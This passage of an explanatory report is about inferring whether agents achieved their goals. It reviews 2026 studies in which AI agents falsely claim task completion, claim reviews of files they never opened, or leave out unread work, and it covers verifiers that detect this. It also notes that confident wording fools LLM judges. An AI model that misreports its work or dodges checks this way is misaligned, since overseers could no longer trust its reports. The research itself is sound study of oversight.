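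The researchers tested the model against human judgements in two experiments. In the first, 20 people watched 16 animated paths through mazes with doors, keys and gems, and chose the most likely goal at several points in each. Some paths were efficient. In others, the agent took a few false steps, had to go back for a key, or used up its keys and locked itself out. Participants earned more money for giving the true goal a higher probability. The researchers excluded two participants who misunderstood the task or guessed indiscriminately.

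In one maze, the agent wanted a red gem and wasted a key on the first of two doors. People recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach the gem. The full model inferred the same goal at that moment. The model with only random actions instead lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow gem, which needed no key.

Across all 16 paths, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87. It fitted best on paths with bad plans, whether the agent then failed or recovered. On paths with only a few false steps, it did slightly worse than models that treat every mistake as a random action. But those simpler models did much worse on bad plans, so the full model is the better choice for an observer who doesn't know what kind of mistake to expect.

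The second experiment used lettered blocks and a list of five possible words. After exclusions, 27 people judged which word the agent was trying to spell as it built a tower. The agent sometimes misspelled the word, placed a block badly or made a slip. In one example, it wanted to spell "pear" but stacked "paer". People identified the word once all four letters were in the tower, and they remained confident while the agent took the tower apart and corrected it. An observer who looked only for a word the tower already spelled would have found none when it read "paer".

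"Paer" is easy to recognise as a mistake because it isn't on the list. If the list had also included "pare", a tower that read "pare" could have been a correct spelling of that word or a misspelling of "pear". To judge which was more likely, the observer would need to know how often the agent scrambles its words, just as the grid observer needs to know how often agents give up.

Both experiments asked people what the agent wanted, not whether it had succeeded. In these puzzles, an observer who knows the goal can easily tell whether the agent reached it, because the whole maze or tower is visible. The models' advantage also depends on a particular assumption about how agents plan badly, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption.

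### Success and luck

So far, an agent has counted as successful if the condition it wanted held at the end, even if the agent had nothing to do with the result. For example, someone who wants a window closed counts as successful if the wind blows it shut before they get there.

The causal links in Hong's graph prevent the program from counting everything that happens to be true as an achievement. In the briefcase example, a chequebook stays at home throughout. The goal of keeping it there is fully achieved at every step, but the program never recognises it because none of the person's actions contributed. For the same reason, the program can't recognise the goal of someone who deliberately left the chequebook at home.

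An observer can also look for the agent's contribution by asking what would have happened without it. In classical planning, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the agent brought about any goal condition that was false at the start and true at the end. In a world where other things also cause changes, the observer has to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

For example, suppose that a lift comes within a minute 60 per cent of the time when nobody calls it and 90 per cent of the time when someone presses the button, and that pressing the button never keeps the lift away. Of every 90 people who press the button and get a lift within a minute, 60 would have got one anyway and 30 got one because they pressed. Each of them got what they wanted, but there is only a one in three chance that pressing made the difference for any given person. An observer can't tell whether it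 did from the final state, because the lift is there in either case.

Comparing the final state with what would have happened without the agent sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a man closes a door that would have swung shut by itself a second later, the final state is the same with or without him, yet he did close the door. Causal links work better in this case because they record which action made the fact true. The comparison works better if he persuades a colleague not to take the chequebook home, since no action moved the chequebook but it would have been moved without him.

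Even an agent that caused the result may not have achieved it in the ordinary sense. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his hold, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. He caused the result he wanted, but he never chose to let go and didn't do it intentionally.

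The desire and the result aren't connected in the right way. The climber's desire made him lose control of his hand, whereas in a deliberate act it would have led him to choose to open it. An observer who saw only the hand open couldn't tell which had happened. Earlier actions might help, for example if the climber had first looked for a foothold he would need once the weight was gone.

Alanqary and colleagues' model makes a simple version of this distinction by treating each action as either following the agent's plan or being a slip. An observer could use it to estimate the probability that the action that completed the goal was a slip. The model wouldn't fully describe the climber's case, because its slips are random and his resulted from what he wanted.

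Whether luck matters depends on why the observer is asking. Someone who needs a window closed may not mind that the wind closed it, but someone who wants to predict what the agent will do next time needs to know whether it succeeded by luck. In CoinRun, an observer who counted coins collected by accident as achievements would wrongly expect a program that always moves right to turn back for a coin it had passed.

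## How much is an agent's own claim of success worth?

An agent can also state or signal that it has finished. Such a completion claim is evidence in the same way as the smile of the man trying to open a door. Its value depends on how often the agent would make the same claim after failing.

Claims of success, meaning that the agent completed its assigned task, matter most with agents built on large language models (LLMs). LLMs generate text and, as agents, can also run commands, edit files and update records. They usually end a task with a message describing what they did, which may be all that the person who assigned it reads.

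### Weighing a claim

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

**odds after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure)**

The weight of a success claim is how often the agent claims success after succeeding, divided by how often it claims success after failing. If an agent claims success after every success and after half of its failures, the weight is 2, and a claim doubles the odds that it succeeded. If it claims success equally often after successes and failures, the weight is 1, and the observer learns nothing from the claim.

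Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing. The study used 9,876 trajectories (full records of an agent's actions and the responses it received) from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In each task, a program plays a customer who wants, for example, a refund or a changed flight, and an LLM agent replies and updates the company's records. Tau2-bench then compares the final state of the simulated system with what the task required, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent said.

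The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" marked a false success, meaning that the agent claimed to have completed a task it had not. Phrases such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were unclear. Advani also labelled 200 of the failures by hand, and 91.5 per cent of those labels matched the sorting. Because the sorting relies on wording, it could still count a true statement about one step of a failed task as a false success.

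The table shows what a claim would be worth in each domain if the agents had claimed every success.

| Domain | Successes | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Unclear, share of failures | P(success) before a claim | After a claim | After a claim, if unclear messages count as claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45% | 17% | 78% | 89% | 85% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | 47% | 24% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
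| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 3% | 18% | 89% | 99.6% | 97% |

In the airline domain, a claim's weight is 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, which raises the odds of success from 3.6 to 7.9. In telecom, only 15 of the 442 failures were false successes, so the weight is about 29. Advani labelled only the failures, so nobody knows how many successes ended with a claim. If some didn't, the true weights would be lower than those in the table.

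The difference between the domains may come from who can check the result. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the system, while in telecom the simulated customer can check its state independently. A customer who can see that the problem remains might prevent a false claim. Advani warns that the gap doesn't prove this, because telecom is the only domain with such a customer, had just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways. An observer can still use the telecom figure to judge claims about similar telecom tasks, but assuming that a second checker would make claims as reliable in other domains is riskier.

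How much weight a claim deserves also depends on the agent. Across the three domains, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent. If the chance of success started at 78 per cent, a claim would raise it to 96 per cent at GPT-5.2's rate, but only to 82 per cent at Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

Advani found an even weaker signal in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving email, shopping, payments and other personal apps. Agents end each task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs always write "success" when they finish, so their claims have a weight of 1. Agents of the other two designs wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8 per cent) of the 1,879 failures where they wrote anything. At that rate, a claim could raise a 50 per cent chance of success to at most 57 per cent.

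Those agents used older models, such as GPT-4o. Advani left out 3,120 trajectories in which the agent stopped without writing a status, so false successes would be a smaller share of all failures. False successes were most common on the easiest tasks, where they made up 88.2 per cent of the failures with a status, compared with 70.1 per cent on the hardest. An agent's claim was therefore the weakest evidence of success on easy tasks, although agents presumably succeed at those more often.

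### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

A narrower way to test a report is to check whether the agent did the work it describes, regardless of how the work turned out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, did this with a test called OverclaimBench. It asks agents to review a collection of files in one of five scenarios:

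- planning a software team's next round of work
- vetting mathematical proofs
- checking the security of a billing service
- reviewing the configuration of computer infrastructure
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release.

The tasks are feasible, and each scenario's files fit within every model's context window. The instructions ask the agent to report how it scoped its review. The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario, except for three scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if the output of the agent's commands included at least one line unique to that file. An LLM judge then compared each report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read.

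The researchers also planted one to four defects in each scenario. The table shows the four possible outcomes and how often agents missed these defects.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
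| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs, and in 80.4 per cent of those runs they misled the reader, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files. Even if every agent that read all the files had said so, only 366 of 775 claims of a complete review (47 per cent) would have been true. Likewise, at most 37 per cent of the reports that mentioned no unread files would have come from a complete review.

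Claude Opus 5 misled readers with false claims, while Grok-4.6 did so mostly by omission. Claude Opus 5 left files unread in 61 runs, claiming a complete review in 36 of them and disclosing the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but failed to mention the gap in another 54. Counting only false claims would make Grok-4.6 look more trustworthy, although it misled readers in 76 per cent of its incomplete runs, compared with 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

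Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. The cause was probably the unread lines rather than the claims themselves, since agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 per cent when they hadn't. Agents that admitted to a gap missed even more defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof scenario, where defects were hard to find. But readers of those admissions knew that the review was incomplete, unlike readers of a false claim.

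The rates may not carry over to easier work. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Their definition of reading is also lenient. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where the agent read something from every file, it read less than half of the lines.

### Reports from real projects

Real users also receive false reports, sometimes about work that went well. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between software developers and their agents. They sampled 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each, and compared the 435 suitable reports with the records of the preceding work. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established, but not merely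 because there was no test.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and three or more in 57 of them. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and some claims could not be confirmed or refuted from the records. The researchers therefore say the figure applies to their sample and is not an estimate of how common unfaithful reports are in the whole collection.

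Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to a different repository from the one in the developer's request. Another created four new to-do files as intended but then reported 14 pending items when there were ten. A false report therefore doesn't always mean that the task failed.

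Online complaints are another source of evidence. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, and 10.3 per cent concerned agents that reported actions they hadn't taken. That percentage doesn't show how often agents do this, because people choose which problems to post about. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which of 23 kinds of failure they had encountered, the answers were almost unrelated to how often each kind appeared on Reddit.

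All these percentages concern false reports, but each is a share of something different.

| Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (Advani, airline) | Failed tasks | A last message that claims completion |
| 80.4% (Smyth and colleagues) | Reviews that left a file unread | A claim of a complete review, or no mention of the gap |
| 37.24% (Yang and colleagues) | Sampled reports, whether or not the work succeeded | Any false or unsupported claim about the work |
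| 10.3% (Mittal and colleagues) | Failures that people described on Reddit | A report of actions that the agent never took |

The percentages depend heavily on the base used. The airline false successes are 45 per cent of failures but only about 10 per cent of all airline tasks, and the misleading reviews are 80.4 per cent of incomplete reviews but 54.6 per cent of all reviews. Even on the same base, the figures would describe different models doing different work, so they can't show that agents are more honest in one setting than another. Of the four figures, only Advani's can serve as P(claim | failure) when the question is whether a task succeeded. The figure from Yang and colleagues is unsuitable because it mixes reports of successful and failed work and counts errors unrelated to completion.

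### Successes that go unreported

The airline calculation assumed that agents claim every success. The table shows how the result changes if they leave some successes unclaimed. It counts unclear messages as no claim.

| Share of airline successes that agents claim | P(success) after a claim | P(success) after no claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 0% |
| 90% | 88% | 39% |
| 80% | 86% | 57% |
| 50% | 80% | 76% |

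Assuming that agents claim every success makes little difference to the value of a claim unless many successes go unclaimed. The assumption matters much more when an agent makes no claim. If agents claim every success, a task that ends without a claim must have failed, but if they claim only 80 per cent of successes, such a task is still more likely to have succeeded than failed.

Some agents leave many successes unreported. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed LLM agents in simulated houses and gave them tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agent sees only what is in front of it and gets no signal that an action has worked. It has to finish with a report before it runs out of steps. The test, VIGIL, separately scores whether the goal condition holds and whether the agent also reported correctly. The table shows the results for four models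 on the same 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Goal condition met | Goal condition met and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B met the goal condition about equally often, but InternVL3.5-38B gave no report in 201 of the 399 tasks where it did so. Instead, it mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out. It gave no report in 661 of the 1,000 tasks and had succeeded in 201 of those, so an observer who got no report should have put the probability of success at 30 per cent, only ten points below its overall success rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro left just 4 of its 577 successes unreported, so a missing report from it was much stronger evidence of failure.

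When agents correctly reported success, they did so within an average of two steps of meeting the goal condition. An observer who knows that an agent normally reports its successes can therefore start to suspect failure soon after a report is due. With an agent like InternVL3.5-38B, waiting longer for a report wouldn't help much.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It rarely failed to report a success, but it falsely reported success on 69.9 per cent of its tasks. Only about 23 per cent of its reports of success were correct, although the small gap between its two columns could be mistaken for a sign of reliable reporting.

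### Why agents make false claims

An agent may honestly misjudge the outcome. This is plausible with the 225 passing tests, because most of what the agent had seen suggested success. Honest mistakes also seem likely in one type of VIGIL task, where the agent only has to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it is on or off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer in only 45.6 per cent of these tasks.

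Misjudgement explains the OverclaimBench results less well, because the agent's own record showed which files it had opened. The agent could still have overlooked this in a long record, which would be careless but not dishonest. Cases where the agent had already recognised the problem are harder to explain as mistakes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that reason that they couldn't verify something, for example because they had no browser, and then report that it works. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than the company's recent models when instructed to assert claims it knows to be false. Those weren't claims about completing a task, but they show that a model can make a false statement without being mistaken.

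The claim may instead be the agent's default way of ending a task. This is true of the two AppWorld designs that write "success" whenever they finish, and it may also explain many of the false reports in VIGIL. For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65 to 88 per cent of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. They acknowledge that an agent that badly misjudged its situation would produce the same pattern.

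Training could also reward the appearance of completion, and Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If graders can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training rewards both, and may penalise an agent that admits its work is incomplete. Alternatively, the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do the work they report. Completing a task and claiming to have completed it then always occur together in training, as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun's training levels. The difference appears only when the work becomes long or tedious while claiming to have done it remains easy.

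Some evidence supports the first of these. Smyth and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, its model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which developers trained a model to predict the results of an agent's actions. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an LLM judge without making the predictions more accurate.

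This explanation is about what causes the behaviour, so either of the others could also be true. Training that rewards confident endings could produce an agent that claims success at the end of every task, or one that is too quick to judge its work complete.

### What developers have measured

Developers also test for false claims, but their measurements don't establish why agents make them. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe each model's tests and known problems, include scores for false completion claims. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the subagents it delegates work to without checking them. Such an agent could mislead the user without having misread anything itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

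According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5 describes the model skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A lack of available evidence can't explain false claims made this way, although the agent may have believed its guesses.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude Fable 5, one of the two models the card covers, misled the reader in 40 of the 53 OverclaimBench runs where it left files unread. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things, so a low rate of dishonesty in one kind of report is weak evidence about another kind.

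### Evidence that would separate the causes

Researchers could test whether an agent's false claims of success are honest misjudgements by giving it the missing fact just before it reports, such as a list of the files it hasn't opened. The agent should then make fewer false claims if it had misjudged the outcome, but about as many if it claims success by default.

Chen and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They told each agent when it was too far from an object or when something blocked its path, but not whether it had met the goal condition. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, which suggests that it had made some of them because it didn't know its actions had failed. But its correct reports rose by only 0.9 points, while tasks that ended with no report rose by 8.5 points. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points and still ended more than half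 of its tasks. This fits better with the model reporting success as a default way to end a task, though it may have needed information about the goal itself.

The weight given to an agent's claim of success should also depend on how the agent can stop. Researchers could test this by giving agents a neutral way to end a task and asking separately whether the task was "complete", "incomplete" or "unsure". If false claims became rare, the original format probably caused many of them. If agents still chose "complete" after failing, misjudgement or a learned preference for looking successful would be a more likely explanation.

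Developers could test the effect of training by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks the work. If the first copy then made more false claims about new tasks, the difference in grading would be the likely cause. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but they report that OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. That suggests training can change how often a model makes false claims, but not that earlier training caused them. The effect may also be limited, since OpenAI's three later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

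## How can a claim of completion be checked?

An observer who doesn't want to rely on an agent's claim can use a verifier, which is a person, program or model that judges whether the agent completed its task. A verifier can test the final state of the world, read the record of the agent's actions, inspect the environment for itself, or compare the agent's report with the record. Whatever evidence it uses, it can mistakenly accept failed work or reject successful work.

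### Comparing the final state with the task

An end-state check examines the state of the world after the agent has stopped, without relying on the agent's own report. The difficulties are getting access to that state and describing precisely what it should contain.

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use end-state checks in *Fara-1.5* to choose training examples for agents that browse the web. They built six simulated websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. Because they control the sites' databases, they can save a copy before the agent starts and compare it with the database after the agent stops. A program lists every row that differs, and an LLM judge decides whether the list shows the change that the task required and nothing else.

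For example, suppose the task is to move a budget meeting from 2 pm to 3 pm, and the comparison finds two differences.

| Calendar entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Budget meeting | 2 pm | 3 pm |
| Team lunch | 12 noon | Deleted |

This agent would pass a test that checked only for a budget meeting at 3 pm, but the database comparison shows that it deleted the lunch. Requiring that nothing else changed constrains all the facts that a goal condition would normally leave open. The judge still has to decide which other changes are acceptable, because moving a meeting might properly change other rows too, such as notifications to invitees.

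Some tasks only ask for information, so a successful agent leaves the database unchanged. For these, the system compares the agent's answer with one it prepared in advance, either directly or as a database query.

Most of the work is in building the websites. A coding agent writes each one from recordings of people using a similar site, and people then review it, typically over three to five rounds. After that, each check takes only a database comparison and a short judgement. The method doesn't work on real websites because the researchers can't see their databases. For those sites, LLM judges write a list of criteria for the task and score the agent's steps against it, and the researchers keep trajectories that score at least 0.8 out of 1.

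In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the results of human-written scripts that checked the end states of 361 computer tasks. The scripts had not passed any failed work, but two reviewers agreed that the scripts had wrongly failed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 34 tasks.

### Reading the record step by step

A trajectory judge reads the record of the agent's actions and their results. It needs no access to the environment and no script for each task, so it can judge new tasks immediately. The judge is usually an LLM, or a vision-language model if the record includes screenshots. A long trajectory can contain dozens of screenshots, and the model can easily miss the ones that matter.

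*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes CRATE, a two-stage method for judging agents that operate phones.

1. For each step, the model receives the task, the agent's action and the screenshot from before that action. It notes anything on the screen that is relevant to the task, and what the action probably did.
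2. The model then reads all these notes together with the task and the final screenshot. It lists the conditions that the task sets and checks each one before giving its verdict.

A 20-step trajectory therefore takes 21 calls to the model, although the first 20 can run at the same time. In the first stage, the model has to predict each action's effect because it isn't given the screenshot that follows. If a tap does nothing, only the notes on later steps or the final screenshot can show this.

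The table compares CRATE with earlier methods, all using the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded) with recall (the share of successful trajectories that the judge accepted). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

| Method | AndroidWorld accuracy | F1 | CRATEBench accuracy | F1 |
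|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench | 74.6% | 0.623 | 53.2% | 0.623 |
| A3, checking a list of required states | 85.1% | 0.638 | 70.5% | 0.625 |
| A3, checking the final state | 91.2% | 0.773 | 82.3% | 0.756 |
| CRATE | 93.0% | 0.833 | 83.9% | 0.815 |

Accuracy is easy to overrate here because most of the agents failed. A judge that rejected every trajectory would be right in 77 per cent of the AndroidWorld cases and 61 per cent of the CRATEBench cases, which is better than SPA-Bench did on either. The test sets are also small, with 116 and 62 trajectories. CRATE's lead in accuracy over checking only the final state is about two trajectories in the first set and one in the second. CRATE also did better when GPT-4o was the judge, but the evidence that reading every step helps is still weak.

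### Judges and confident wording

CRATE's test sets include failures that are easy to recognise, such as an agent stopping halfway. Advani gave LLM judges the harder task of telling false successes from real ones in the customer-service trajectories described earlier, where both usually end with a message that sounds as if the work is done.

To measure this, Advani used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge scores every trajectory on how likely it is to have failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, counting ties as half. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes score 0.6 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge gets 1 and a judge that guesses gets 0.5.

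Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with five kinds of prompt. Some prompts included a checklist or instructions to go through the record turn by turn. Others left out the agent's final message, or everything the agent had written. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the final message, compared with 0.576 when it read the whole record. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise the best score, which was then 0.632.

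The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Advani also had them score honest failures, where the agent admitted that it hadn't done the task. A judge that looked only at outcomes would score these about the same as false successes, since both are failures. But AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed than the false successes. An agent could therefore get a better verdict for the same failed work by describing it confidently.

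Advani reports that judges also did badly on AppWorld, the tasks involving personal apps, where the best AUROC was 0.54. This result is harder to interpret because the test contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures but no successful trajectories. A judge that correctly and confidently rejected all 200 would have scored only 0.5.

### Simple text classifiers

Much simpler programs did better than the judges on the customer-service tasks. Advani trained classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the agent's final message, giving less weight to words that appear in many messages. On tasks that weren't in the training data, two of these classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better, at 0.83. A word-based classifier takes about 1 millisecond per trajectory, compared with about 4 seconds for an LLM judge.

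The classifiers might have an unfair advantage because Advani identified false successes by their wording, but hiding the 30 words most closely tied to those labels barely changed the result. A classifier that read everything except the final message scored 0.924, and one that read only that message scored 0.934, though some tasks in this test appeared in both the training and test data.

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 still makes many mistakes when false successes are rare. The table shows the precision and recall if one of the classifiers flags the most suspicious trajectories for a person to review. Precision is now the share of flagged trajectories that are false successes, and recall is the share of false successes that the classifier flags.

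| Share of trajectories flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Of every 1,000 trajectories in this data, about 70 are false successes. If the classifier flags 100, about 50 are false successes and about 50 are false alarms, and it misses about 20 false successes. These flags would be useful to a reviewer, but a company couldn't automatically reverse every flagged transaction.

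Advani says that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review, but this comparison is misleading. With 10 per cent of cases flagged, the judge had a recall of 13 per cent and a precision of 58 per cent. These figures imply that nearly half of the judge's test cases were false successes, so even a perfect judge would have had a recall of about 22 per cent. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so it is the better evidence that the classifiers did well.

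The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of their training tasks. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the other way round, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, it recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Rewriting honest failures in a confident style reversed the verdicts of both the classifiers and the judges in roughly 20 to 25 per cent of cases. An agent that learned to avoid suspicious phrases could become harder to detect without becoming more reliable.

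### When the verifier sees a shortened record

Trajectory judges often receive a shortened record. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how this affects their verdicts. They took cases where a verifier had judged the full record correctly, then showed the verifier the same trajectory with part of the evidence hidden. The correct verdict stayed the same. The table shows how often the verifier then gave a wrong verdict or none.

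| How the record is shortened | Correct judgements lost |
|---|---|
| Several operations appear as one larger action | 31.0% |
| Another agent does part of the work, and only its result appears | 30.9% |
| A marker replaces the earlier history | 20.3% |

These figures are averages over four sets of test cases, seven models and four ways of prompting them. The cases include judging whether a single step was correct or an action was safe, so the figures aren't specific to claims of completion. They do show a weakness in checking work that an agent has delegated to subagents. A verifier that sees only what a subagent reported back has to rely on the subagent's account of its own work, just as a person reading the main agent's report has to rely on the main agent's account.

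When evidence was missing, verifiers that gave a verdict straight away were more likely to get it wrong, while those that first had to identify the evidence for their verdict were more likely to give no verdict. With several operations shown as one, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18.3 per cent of its correct judgements on one set of cases when it answered directly and 33.2 per cent when it had to cite evidence. Requiring evidence may still be preferable in practice, because a missing verdict can prompt someone to fetch the full record, whereas a wrong verdict gives no sign that anything is missing.

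Restoring the hidden evidence corrected 85.5 per cent of the judgements that had become wrong without it, but introduced errors in 5.2 per cent of those that had stayed correct. Some of the recovery came from rerunning the verifier, but restoring the exact record worked best. Sheshanarayana and Goli counted only judgements that were correct at first, so their figures exclude any mistakes that the shorter record fixed.

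### Inspecting the environment

Even a complete record may not show whether the agent succeeded. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks an agent to turn on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opens the notification panel and clicks the switch, but the panel disappears, leaving only the desktop. The agent reports success. No screenshot shows whether the switch moved, so a judge that reads only the record has to guess.

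Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, can also use the computer after the agent has finished. In this case, it first looked at the earlier screenshots and found that the switch was off just before the click. A notification about software updates was still showing on the desktop, which suggested that the mode was off. VAGEN then opened the notification panel and saw that the switch was still off. After confirming this with text commands, it reported with high confidence that the agent had failed.

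VAGEN starts with the cheapest evidence and stops as soon as it has enough for a verdict:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning, which may be wrong.
2. If that isn't enough, it looks at earlier screenshots that seem relevant.
3. If the answer is still unclear, it inspects the computer by running commands or opening programs.

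The table shows how often VAGEN and other verifiers agreed with labels that people had checked. The two agents worked on the same 361 tasks, and every verifier used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Verifier | Evidence | Accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's work | Accuracy on UI-TARS-1.5-7B's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| FullTrajEval | All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 85.3% |
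| ProRe | Mainly inspection of the environment | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | The record, then inspection if needed | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The model and the tasks are the same throughout, so the differences must come from the evidence and how each method uses it. The same model did best in Advani's tests, but even there it could hardly tell false successes from real ones. The two results aren't directly comparable because Cui and colleagues' tests include failures of every kind. Still, they suggest that a verifier's evidence matters at least as much as its model.

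Inspecting the computer takes time. VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps to check Claude Sonnet 4.5's work, which took the agent 28.5 steps to do. When it could not inspect the computer, VAGEN took only 6.4 steps, but its agreement with the test scripts fell from 83.1 to 78.5 per cent. ProRe, which relies less on the record, needed 25.2 steps and about twice as many screenshots as VAGEN.

A verifier that can operate a computer can also change what it is checking. For example, it could switch on "Do Not Disturb" by accident and then conclude that the agent had succeeded. When Cui and colleagues ran tests in which VAGEN checked the same result several times, they told it not to alter anything important and used a second LLM to enforce this. They recommend running such verifiers in an isolated environment with limited permissions. An inspection also shows only the state at the time of the check. If someone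 else has switched the mode off since the agent finished, the verifier needs the record of the agent's actions to avoid wrongly concluding that the agent failed.

### What an accurate verifier is worth

A verifier's approval is weaker evidence of success when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 90 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures. If the agent succeeds on half of its tasks, 90 per cent of the approved results are real successes. If it succeeds on only a tenth, 50 per cent are, because in every 100 tasks the verifier approves 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures.

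This also limits what an observer can gain by having the agent try again. Cui and colleagues consider an agent that makes N attempts at a task and keeps one that the verifier approves, or a random one if it approves none. The probability that the chosen attempt is a success is

**P(success) = (p × a / k) × (1 − (1 − k)ᴺ) + p × (1 − a) × (1 − k)ᴺ⁻¹**

where p is the agent's success rate, a is the verifier's accuracy, and k is the probability that the verifier approves an attempt, which is p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a). With a verifier that is 90 per cent accurate, five attempts raise a success rate of 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent, and a success rate of 10 per cent to about 32 per cent. However many attempts the weaker agent makes, it can't get past 50 per cent. The formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different attempts are independent. If the agent keeps making an error that the verifier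 can't see, further attempts will help less.

### Checking each statement in a report

The verifiers described so far give one verdict on the whole task. Claim-level checking compares each statement in the agent's report with the record, so it can also find errors in reports of work that succeeded. Yang and colleagues, who found the previously described false reports in real coding projects, developed a program called FaithDetector to do this.

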